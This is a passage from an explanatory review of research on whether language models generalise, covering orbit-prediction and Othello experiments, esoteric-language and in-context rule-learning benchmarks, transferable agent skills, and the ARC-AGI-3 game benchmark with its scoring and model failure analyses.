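where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. If the model had worked out orbits from forces, it should have needed few examples. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

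In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions in each of five random samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that directly received the planets' masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

Similar experiments with the board game Othello suggest that models instead learn roughly as much about the board as they need for the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, and the models learned to make mostly legal ones. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a model often got it wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Models that kept better track of the board also transferred better when fine-tuned on new questions about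 it, such as which player had more tiles.

The planetary result depends heavily on how the researchers presented the data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the model starts with no information about which tokens are neighbours. They found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, so it could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

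Liu and colleagues changed the setup by giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the positions during training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors, and limiting how far back it could look. With a long record of past positions, the model fitted an ellipse, the shape Kepler found for planetary orbits, and continued it. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The short record ruled out fitting a long curve but was still enough for prediction, because over short time steps a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones.

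Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law from orbits, and the original failure does not show a general limit. But people chose the changes, and the last one builds in a fact about how physical laws work. Liu and colleagues' model also had less to learn, because they used simplified orbits around a sun of fixed mass, whereas the masses varied across solar systems in the original experiment.

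### From small models to frontier models

Positive results from small models carry over to larger ones more easily than negative results do. A two-layer transformer that learns a general copying rule shows that ordinary training can produce one, and Song and colleagues later found the same kind of attention head in models with 70 billion weights. A small model's failure, however, may be due to a narrow training set or an unsuitable design. Bhatia's model was trained only on solutions to scrambled boards, and the tiny DataAlchemy models only on letter puzzles. A frontier model's training data probably includes text about easy puzzles as well as hard ones, and the model can write down the current position before it chooses a move.

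The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' two-step questions. A well-known fact appears in many combinations in a large collection of text, so training favours storing it wherever it is needed. Their explanation predicts that models will do worse with obscure facts that appear only once or twice, at least when they have to answer without a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues accept that their artificial setting differs from practice.

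The interpretability studies of 2026 strengthen the positive case by showing reuse in a pretrained language model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is small and dates from 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far behind the frontier. A larger model might have more general mechanisms, or just more room for special cases. A model that has a reusable mechanism may also fail to apply it at the right time. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, cite research from 2022 to 2026 for their view that even current models are unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

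## Can models learn unfamiliar rules while in use, and reuse them later?

Users often need a model to follow rules that its training data barely covered, such as the procedures in a new product's manual. The model then has to learn the rules from the prompt. This doesn't change its weights, so what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone has written it down. Researchers therefore test separately whether a model can learn a rule from the prompt and whether what it learned helps on later tasks.

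### Programming from documentation

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench contains 80 programming problems set in five deliberately awkward languages. Every prompt included the language's documentation, so the models had all the rules they needed.

One of these languages, Brainfuck, has eight commands and a row of 30,000 cells, each holding a number. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` add or subtract 1, and the steps between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is 0. A comma reads a character and a full stop prints one. This program adds 2 and 3:

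`++>+++<[->+<]`

It puts 2 in the first cell and 3 in the second, then returns to the first. The part in brackets takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first is empty, which leaves 5 in the second.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one. In the awkward languages, no model solved more than nine. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, which had the best or joint best score in each language.

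| Language | Public repositories | Documentation only | With three solved examples | With test results and up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

All the solved problems came from the easiest group of 20, and eight independent attempts at each problem raised the scores only slightly.

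Solved examples made little difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, although the scores they list for the five models imply about 0.3. Either gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But they cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help mainly when a model can connect them to something it already knows.

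In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs with valid syntax, but many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. In Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, it often added visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. However, Sharma and Chopra say the language ignores such characters. The interpreter seems to have been stricter than the language, which may partly explain the score of zero.

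Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores largely to how rare the languages are. But Brainfuck has over 20 times as many public repositories as Befunge-98, and the models did worse in it. The languages' difficult design probably matters too. Adding two whole numbers, one of the easy problems, takes one line in Python, but in Brainfuck the numbers arrive as characters, may have minus signs, and can be too large for a cell, which holds at most 255. To add 999 and 1, a program therefore has to carry digits from cell to cell. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have hurt models that reason at length, if their reasoning counted towards it.

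The scores are therefore good evidence that models from early 2026 could not write substantial programs in these languages from documentation, but weaker evidence that they failed because the languages were unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

### Artificial languages drawn at random

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used much simpler rules. It based each task on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that can change state each time it reads a symbol.

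A two-state automaton can keep track of whether it has read an even or odd number of a's. It changes state at every a and ignores other letters. If it outputs 1 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd, it produces the following record, in which each letter comes before its output:

`a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?`

The last letter is the sixth a, so the missing output is 1. In the experiment, the model received 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and had to predict the 30th output. In a second task, it received 30 strings that an automaton accepts and had to complete another.

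Drawing automata at random guarantees new ones only if the family is very large, which isn't the case for small automata. A two-state automaton that reads three letters has six transitions, one for each letter in each state, and each can lead to either state. Each state can output 0 or 1, so there are only

2⁶ × 2² = 256

such automata. Gupta and colleagues used three states, which gives 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464 automata, or 78,786 if one ignores differences in how the states are labelled. A web-sized text collection could in principle include examples of them all, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their argument against memorisation works only for larger automata. With ten states, for instance, there are more than 10²⁷.

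The particular strings were still almost certainly new, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible 30-letter strings made from three letters. Memorising the automata would also have raised the models' scores, so it can't explain poor results.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram programs, which look up the last few symbols in the earlier text and predict whatever followed them. The record above ends in 1, a, 0, a. The same sequence occurred once before, followed by 1, so the program correctly predicts 1. The rule involves counting, but the program only matches symbols, so it fails when the state can't be worked out from the last few.

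All the language models, with or without a chain of thought, did worse than the n-gram programs. Most were open models from 2024, but the test also included o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The models should have been able to match these programs, since a transformer can represent an n-gram rule and the induction heads in large pretrained models already do something similar.

The n-gram programs may have done better partly because the researchers had built a suitable strategy into them. The prompts used for the main results described the task only as continuing a sequence, so the language models had to find a strategy themselves. Gupta and colleagues also cite research by Akyürek and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on records from automata learned new automata better than n-gram programs did. The language models' failure therefore seems to come from what general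 training teaches rather than from the transformer design.

An earlier version, *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, contrasts learning individual languages with having a general theory of language. The experiment supports that contrast only weakly, because a rule about strings of three letters has little in common with the grammar of English or Python.

### Manuals and invented laws

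In practice, people are more likely to give a model a long document than a string of symbols. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 documents or collections of documents, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents include the legal system of a fictional country, with precedents for deciding new cases, and the technical manual of an invented drone-delivery company. Others contain experimental data from which the model has to work out a pattern. The average length is 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000.

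The experts invented material, altered real facts or chose obscure and recent sources, so that models could not rely on memory. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that when Dou and colleagues removed the documents from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them, which is good evidence that these precautions worked.

Given the documents, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required finding laws in data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues found that many failures occurred because the models ignored material in the documents.

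The scoring makes these results look worse than the models' grasp of the documents may have been. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and the model must meet all of them. If a task has 17 criteria and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 92%, it solves the task with probability

0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24%

GPT-5.1 could therefore have got its score by learning most of what a document required and missing one or two points, so the score does not show that the model failed to learn three-quarters of the material. Even one missed point may matter a great deal in a legal ruling or a safety procedure.

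Missing information does not explain the failures well either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that the task or document stated 71.6% of the requirements explicitly, and that only 0.4% could not be derived from it. The study also tried twelve methods of helping models, such as improving retrieval or having the model check its work, but these gave limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt.

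GPT-5.1 is several releases older than the leading models of October 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what they can do. The comparison with people is also uncertain. Dou and colleagues say humans learn from context naturally, but experts needed about 20 hours to write each document and its tasks, and a person reading one for the first time might also miss some criteria.

### How a model can keep a lesson

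To use a lesson in a later conversation, a model needs a record outside its weights, usually text that a harness adds to the prompt. One common form is a skill, which has a name, a description of when to use it and instructions. Some skills also include programs or reference material. An agent loads a skill when its description fits the task.

For example, a model that fails to check a spreadsheet after editing it could save an instruction to reopen the file and inspect the changed cells. That instruction might then help with other spreadsheets. Researchers test whether such lessons transfer by taking them from one group of tasks and giving them to a model working on another.

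### From small mazes to larger ones

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) collected lessons from mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. They had DeepSeek V3 write out each step of its route, including which moves were possible from each cell. A conventional program then found the first mistake and supplied the right answer. A typical correction was that the only possible moves from cell (3, 4) are north and south.

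They added these corrections to the prompt and tested the model on 100 mazes of 15 × 15 cells, with no further checking.

| Practice problems on 10 × 10 mazes | Success on 15 × 15 mazes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 60 | 31% |
| 120 | 49% |

The improvement is far larger than chance would produce. It is less clear how much worse the model did on the larger mazes, because the paper gives two different results for the small ones. One table lists 57% success after 120 problems, but the text gives a peak of 37–39%.

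Knowing where the walls are in one maze doesn't help in another, so the model must have learned something more general from the corrections. Kumar and Cohen suggest that it learned types of constraint, for example that walls to the east and west leave only moves north or south. It may also have learned something simpler, such as to look up the walls before each move.

A control experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 gives some support to the simpler explanation. When the prompt included a drawing of the maze, randomly chosen examples of correct steps were almost as useful as corrections of the model's earlier mistakes. The model solved 51% of 10 × 10 mazes with the examples and 57% with the corrections. Without the drawing, however, the corrections were much more useful, and the model solved 30% of the mazes with them but 8% with the examples.

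When Kumar and Cohen moved corrections from a two-room map to a maze, those about staying inside the grid helped, but those about the layout of the rooms did not.

### From retail to airline and telecom service

Kumar and Cohen's lessons came from a program that knew the right answers. In *SkillComposer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write a skill from the record of an attempt, combine similar skills into a broader one, and improve a skill after further attempts. They fine-tuned it on about 7,000 examples, keeping only those in which the new skill raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points.

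The customer-service examples all concerned retail, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the skill writer on simulated airline and telecom service, where an agent has to follow the company's policies and use its software. The agent was either the original Qwen3.5-4B or the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

| Skills given to the agent | Airline, 4B | Telecom, 4B | Airline, 27B | Telecom, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
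| None | 68.8 | 93.1 | 77.5 | 94.4 |
| From a fixed library | 75.0 | 92.5 | 73.8 | 97.5 |
| Written and revised during the test task | 78.8 | 98.1 | 83.5 | 98.8 |
| From the library, then revised during the test task | 82.5 | 95.6 | 81.3 | 98.8 |

The largest gains came from skills that the writer revised during the test, between the agent's attempts at the same task. This shows some adaptation without access to the right answers, but it isn't the same as reusing a finished lesson. Zhang and colleagues also reported the best round of revision for each setting, which probably inflates these scores somewhat.

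The fixed library is a better test of reuse. It helped the smaller agent with airline tasks but made the larger one worse. Zhang and colleagues built the library from the benchmark's own training tasks, which may have included airline and telecom cases. Their cross-industry test therefore mainly measured the ability to write skills, rather than whether a retail procedure works for an airline.

The combined method raised the smaller agent's airline score by 13.7 points with the retail-trained writer and by 8.7 with the same model before training, so the training accounts for only 5.0 points. When the writer started without a library, training lowered this agent's airline score slightly, from 80.0 to 78.8. Nearly all the airline scores are multiples of 1.25, as would be expected from 20 tasks with four attempts at each. With so few tasks, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

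Saved lessons can also make a model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tested MemP, an existing method that stores procedures from successful attempts. It lowered the larger model's score on programming problems from 79.7% to 66.3%.

### From spreadsheets to questions about tables

A skill may work well for the model it was written for and badly for another. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Skill Transfer*, using a spreadsheet skill published by Anthropic. On a set of spreadsheet-editing requests, the skill raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. In six of eight pairings of a weaker model with a task, the model did worse with the original skill than with no skill.

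Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model fills in steps that a skill leaves out, such as inspecting the file first and checking the result. They therefore compared how GPT-5.4 and each weaker model carried out the same tasks. One agent running on GPT-5.4 identified the missing steps, and another added them to the skill. After several rounds, Lan and colleagues kept the version of the skill that did best on a separate set of tasks.

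They then tried the revised spreadsheet skill on 250 items from WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about facts in tables. The model had to write each answer in a spreadsheet cell.

| Model | Original skill | Revised skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.6% | 77.6% |

The rise for GPT-4.1-mini is too large to be chance, but the rise for GPT-5.4-mini is five questions and could well be chance. The revised skill was compared only with the original one, so neither result shows how much better it is than no skill at all. If the original skill did harm here too, some of the gain may come from undoing that harm.

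This is also fairly near transfer. Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to steps such as addressing the right cell and putting the answer in the right place, which both tasks require. The revised skill may have helped GPT-4.1-mini more with handling the file than with understanding the question.

A stronger model doesn't always gain less. On the original spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3% with skills that Lan and colleagues had adapted for weaker models. Spelling out a step can apparently help a model that already takes it most of the time. GPT-5.4-mini may have gained little on table questions because the missing steps caused few errors.

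### Does the model generalise, or does the text?

When a written skill works on a new task, this may owe little to the model's own ability to generalise. For example, an instruction to check every formula after editing a spreadsheet already applies to any spreadsheet with formulas. Whoever wrote it decided which part of the earlier experience would matter elsewhere, and the model only has to follow it. The table shows who made those decisions in the three studies.

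| Study | Source of the lessons | How the researchers selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Cohen | A program that knew the correct moves | The program found the model's first mistake |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model fine-tuned to write skills | Training used only skills that raised success rates |
| Lan and colleagues | A published skill, revised by GPT-5.4 | The best version on a separate set of tasks |

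Kumar and Cohen also replaced the program's answers with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but still used the program to locate the mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 then solved 35% of the mazes instead of 55%. The quality of the lessons therefore depended partly on a source that already knew the rules.

Lessons from one model can also help another. Kumar and Cohen gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the corrections they had collected from DeepSeek V3's mistakes, and 90% of its routes obeyed the rules of the maze. They did not test Claude on the same prompt without the corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections helped. Zhang and colleagues' results are clearer. Skills from the 4B writer raised the larger agent's overall customer-service score from 83.5 to 88.0 when the writer revised them during the task.

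But the text can't explain all of the results. With the same revised spreadsheet skill, GPT-4.1-mini completed 48.5% of the editing tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 76.5%. GPT-5.4 was more capable to begin with, and it still had to interpret the instructions for each file. The maze corrections are a better example of the model itself generalising, because they described individual cells and did not state a rule for larger mazes.

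Choosing the right skill also requires generalisation, since two problems can have the same structure but very different descriptions, as with He and colleagues' search trees and clinic appointments. In *OPTSKILLS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system to address this for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. A language model removes names and background details from each problem and identifies the quantities, limits and goal. The system then groups problems by this structure and writes a skill for each group, using known answers to separate successful attempts from failures.

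After learning from one collection of problems, the system scored 72.79% on another, NLCO. That score includes what the underlying model could already do, so it does not show how much of the performance came from transfer. The language model finds the common structure, but the researchers decided that it should look for structure and ignore the story. A model adapting on its own would have to make that decision itself.

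A stricter test would have a model write a skill from its own attempts, without known answers or selection by researchers, and then use it unchanged on a different kind of task. The control would be the same model without the skill. Zhang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, in which human-curated skills helped agents substantially but skills that models wrote for themselves gave no gain on average. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with a fixed skill library comes fairly close to this test, although the library's writer had special training. With the library, the smaller agent's overall customer-service score rose from 79.5 to 81.0, and the larger agent's fell from 83.5 to 83.3.

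## Can models work out an unknown environment by acting in it?

A model in an unknown environment has no manual to learn the rules from, so it has to try actions, see what changes, and work out both how the environment behaves and what the goal is. The best-known tests of this ability come from the ARC series, which François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

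### Grid puzzles

The first two versions of ARC don't involve acting in an environment. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and that together they solved every puzzle.

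Computers did badly on these puzzles for years. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks and their contests. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that a long chain of thought also worked. Models that answer without one still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

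ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 contest, a model with 4 billion weights, scored 24%. By 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

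Both versions give the solver all the evidence at once. Someone exploring a new environment also has to decide what evidence to look for.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small handmade games, each divided into levels. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The possible controls are five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell, but each game uses only some of them and the player isn't told what they do. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't matter. In the prompt, the model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

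ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a public game, cd82, in which the player controls a container. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The goal is to reproduce a pattern at the top left of the screen by turning the container the right way before dipping it. The player has to discover all of this, including that the pattern is a target.

The designers tried to keep general knowledge from deciding the outcome. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from one another. They considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than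 two separate programs combined.

They also guarded against lucky wins. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy introduction, which random play can sometimes beat. In the game ls20, random play beats it once in 355 tries. Later levels had to remain unbeaten after a million random actions.

The levels in ARC-AGI-3 also test transfer directly, because later ones combine what the player learned earlier. For example, a model that finds a rule on Level 1 has to use it on Level 2 along with something new.

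Official scores for commercial models come from 55 semi-private games. Another 55 are reserved for the contest, and the remaining 25 are public. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

### What it means that people solve every game

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. The Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level. This rule guarantees its claim that people can solve 100% of the games. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games with 486 participants and kept 135.

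The claim also doesn't mean that any one person could finish all the games. At least six of the ten testers finished many of them, but most testers may have failed on some games. The testers had a reason to try, since they received $115–140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. The Foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

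### How the scoring works

A model could eventually win some games by trying everything. The Foundation says the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. The winner, a small image-processing network, learned which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of the positions it had seen, scored 6.71%.

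ARC-AGI-3 therefore rewards efficiency. If people need h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that uses 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%. The Foundation stops an official run on a level after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%. A model that needed 100 actions would therefore get nothing, rather than the 1% it would get without the cutoff.

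The value of h is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. It excludes everyone who gave up, so it represents a typical successful player more than a typical person.

The limit of 1.15 gives a model some credit for beating people without letting one shortcut dominate its score. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, the text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, but the formula squares the limit and allows 132%. This discrepancy makes little difference to the final result because a separate limit caps the score for a whole game at 100%.

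Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice and the fifth five times, out of a total of 15. Suppose that a model matches people on Level 1, takes twice as many actions on Level 2 and four times as many on Level 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

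This model completed three levels out of five, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model learned almost nothing. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto reads GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% as solving fewer than one game in ten, but a model that finished every level of every game would get the same score if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as a human. Alberto also writes that people reliably score over 90%, but a person who needed 10% more actions than the baseline on every level would score 83%.

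The scoring was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and a model got no credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score then was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the revised paper, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%. A more lenient baseline should raise scores, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must have changed too. Every model tested at launch scored below 1% under both scoring methods.

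### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

| Model | Reported | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% |

These scores all come from the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. Scores depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves more of its earlier reasoning.

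Scores rose more than a hundredfold within two generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against an argument that the Foundation made when it launched the games. It said that reasoning models could automate any field where they had enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, but had limited ability in new fields. Unfamiliar games with hidden goals were supposed to provide neither, so if the argument were right, scores should have stayed low until developers found a new approach. But developers may have supplied the missing knowledge by training on similar games.

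ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This can't be true of all levels in the 62.7% run, because beating people on 96% of levels would give a score above 90%, even if the other 4% were all high-value final levels. The claim fits the 99.9% run much better. With the standard harness, Astra either failed to finish many levels or took noticeably more actions than people. For instance, taking 26% more actions on every level would lower a perfect score to 63%.

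Astra's results also show a trade-off between thinking and exploring. Developers can set how much the model reasons before it acts, and more reasoning raised its score and lowered the total cost.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

At the maximum setting, Astra solved games in fewer actions, so ARC Prize had to call the model less often. It apparently got more information out of each observation, which is close to what Chollet means by efficiency. But the benchmark counts only actions, so the score measures how much experience Astra needed, not how much thinking it did to learn from that experience. At about $475 per game, Astra may have considered far more possibilities between actions than a person does in eight minutes.

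### Noticing an effect without finding the rule

To find out why the models failed, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning isn't visible in the standard test, so ARC Prize used separate runs in which it asked the model for explicit descriptions.

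Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out why it mattered. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container and then paint the target pattern, and it scored zero. Its observations were correct, so misperception can't explain the failure.

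The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. They took them for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and used their actions to test rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which involves combining keys, as Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball. Many models made a similar mistake on the car-wash question by giving the answer that usually fits questions about short trips. In a game, though, the next few actions should reveal the mistake, so a model that persists in it is also failing to use that evidence.

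Winning a level could make this worse. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished Level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing a click teleported its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus now believed it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

Bayes' rule shows why the win should not have made Opus more confident. For two competing theories A and B,

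P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

The same clicks won Level 1 whichever theory was right. If both theories predicted the win equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Failures on Level 2 are far more informative. Suppose a click should fill a target 90% of the time under theory A and 10% under theory B. Three failed clicks then divide the odds in favour of A by 9³, or 729. A player who learned from the evidence would drop theory A after a few clicks.

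GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory at all, whereas Opus 4.7 settled on one too early. In ar25, a game in which two objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two targets and a second character that the player could switch to, but never acted on this. Neither model used its actions effectively to decide between theories.

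### Turning observations into equations

ARC Prize's analyses suggest that later models describe games in more general terms. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8 interpreted games as systems of objects, whereas Opus 4.7 had interpreted them as pictures. In the game ar25, Opus 4.8 inferred by the fifth frame that two objects were reflections about column 31, because one had moved three cells left while the other moved three right. It finished the level in 24 actions. In dc22, it worked out after 30 frames that switches connected the parts of a maze, and it completed three levels. Opus 4.7 had used 295 actions there without discovering which object it controlled. But Opus 4.8 still committed to a wrong intermediate goal after its early successes, and it scored only 1.5% overall.

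These accounts need some caution, because ARC Prize's two descriptions of Opus 4.7 in ar25 disagree. According to one, the model recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth action; according to the other, it took 136 actions of trial and error and never stated the rule. The two may describe different runs, in which case a single run is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Claude Opus 5 went further and wrote the rules as algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it formulated equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. For a mirror at column c, an object at column x has its reflection at

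x′ = 2c − x

With the mirror at column 31, an object at column 28 has its reflection at column 34. If the object moves three cells left to column 25, the reflection moves to column 37.

An equation like this can carry over to a new level more easily than a list of observations. On Level 2 of ar25, the player can move the mirror. A player who has only noticed that the objects move in opposite directions doesn't know where the reflection will now appear, but one who has the equation only has to change c. If the mirror moves to column 35, the reflection of an object at column 28 appears at column 42. On Level 2, Opus 4.7 discovered after 227 steps that the mirror could move, but then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes.

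Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. Astra wrote game rules in logical form and invented a shorthand for tracking the current position and planning its moves. ARC Prize regards this as a key behaviour in Astra's success. That is plausible, since a compact description is easier to keep in notes, but ARC Prize's comparison of models doesn't show that the notation caused the higher scores. Researchers could test this by allowing the same model to use such notation in some runs and forbidding it in others.

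People can also push a model towards this approach. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize of 2026, for contest entries up to 30 June, with a system in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs chose to treat each game as a programming problem, whereas ARC Prize says Astra developed its own notation.

A smaller test suggests that some of the progress may be narrow. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private collection of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised them from earlier experience. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

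Earlier models similarly kept mistaking games for Tetris, but here the guess about the game was sometimes right. A model that recognises a type of game has usefully transferred something it learned before, but it hasn't shown that it can learn the rules by acting. But Witness is weak evidence of a general limit, because the contrast comes from individual games and Astra was released after Ning's test of Opus 5.

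Astra's 62.7% is much stronger evidence that a model can learn by acting, because it covers 55 private games that the designers made to differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal. A player can therefore trust a rule after seeing it work a few times. In a business or a laboratory, results vary by chance and conditions may change gradually, so it is harder to tell whether a prediction failed because the rule was wrong, because it has stopped applying, or because of bad luck.

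## How much of the adapting is done by the model itself?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The weights were the same in both runs, so the harness accounts for most of the difference. Developers can also help a model beforehand by training it on similar games. To tell whether a model adapts on its own, researchers have to separate its contribution from both kinds of help.

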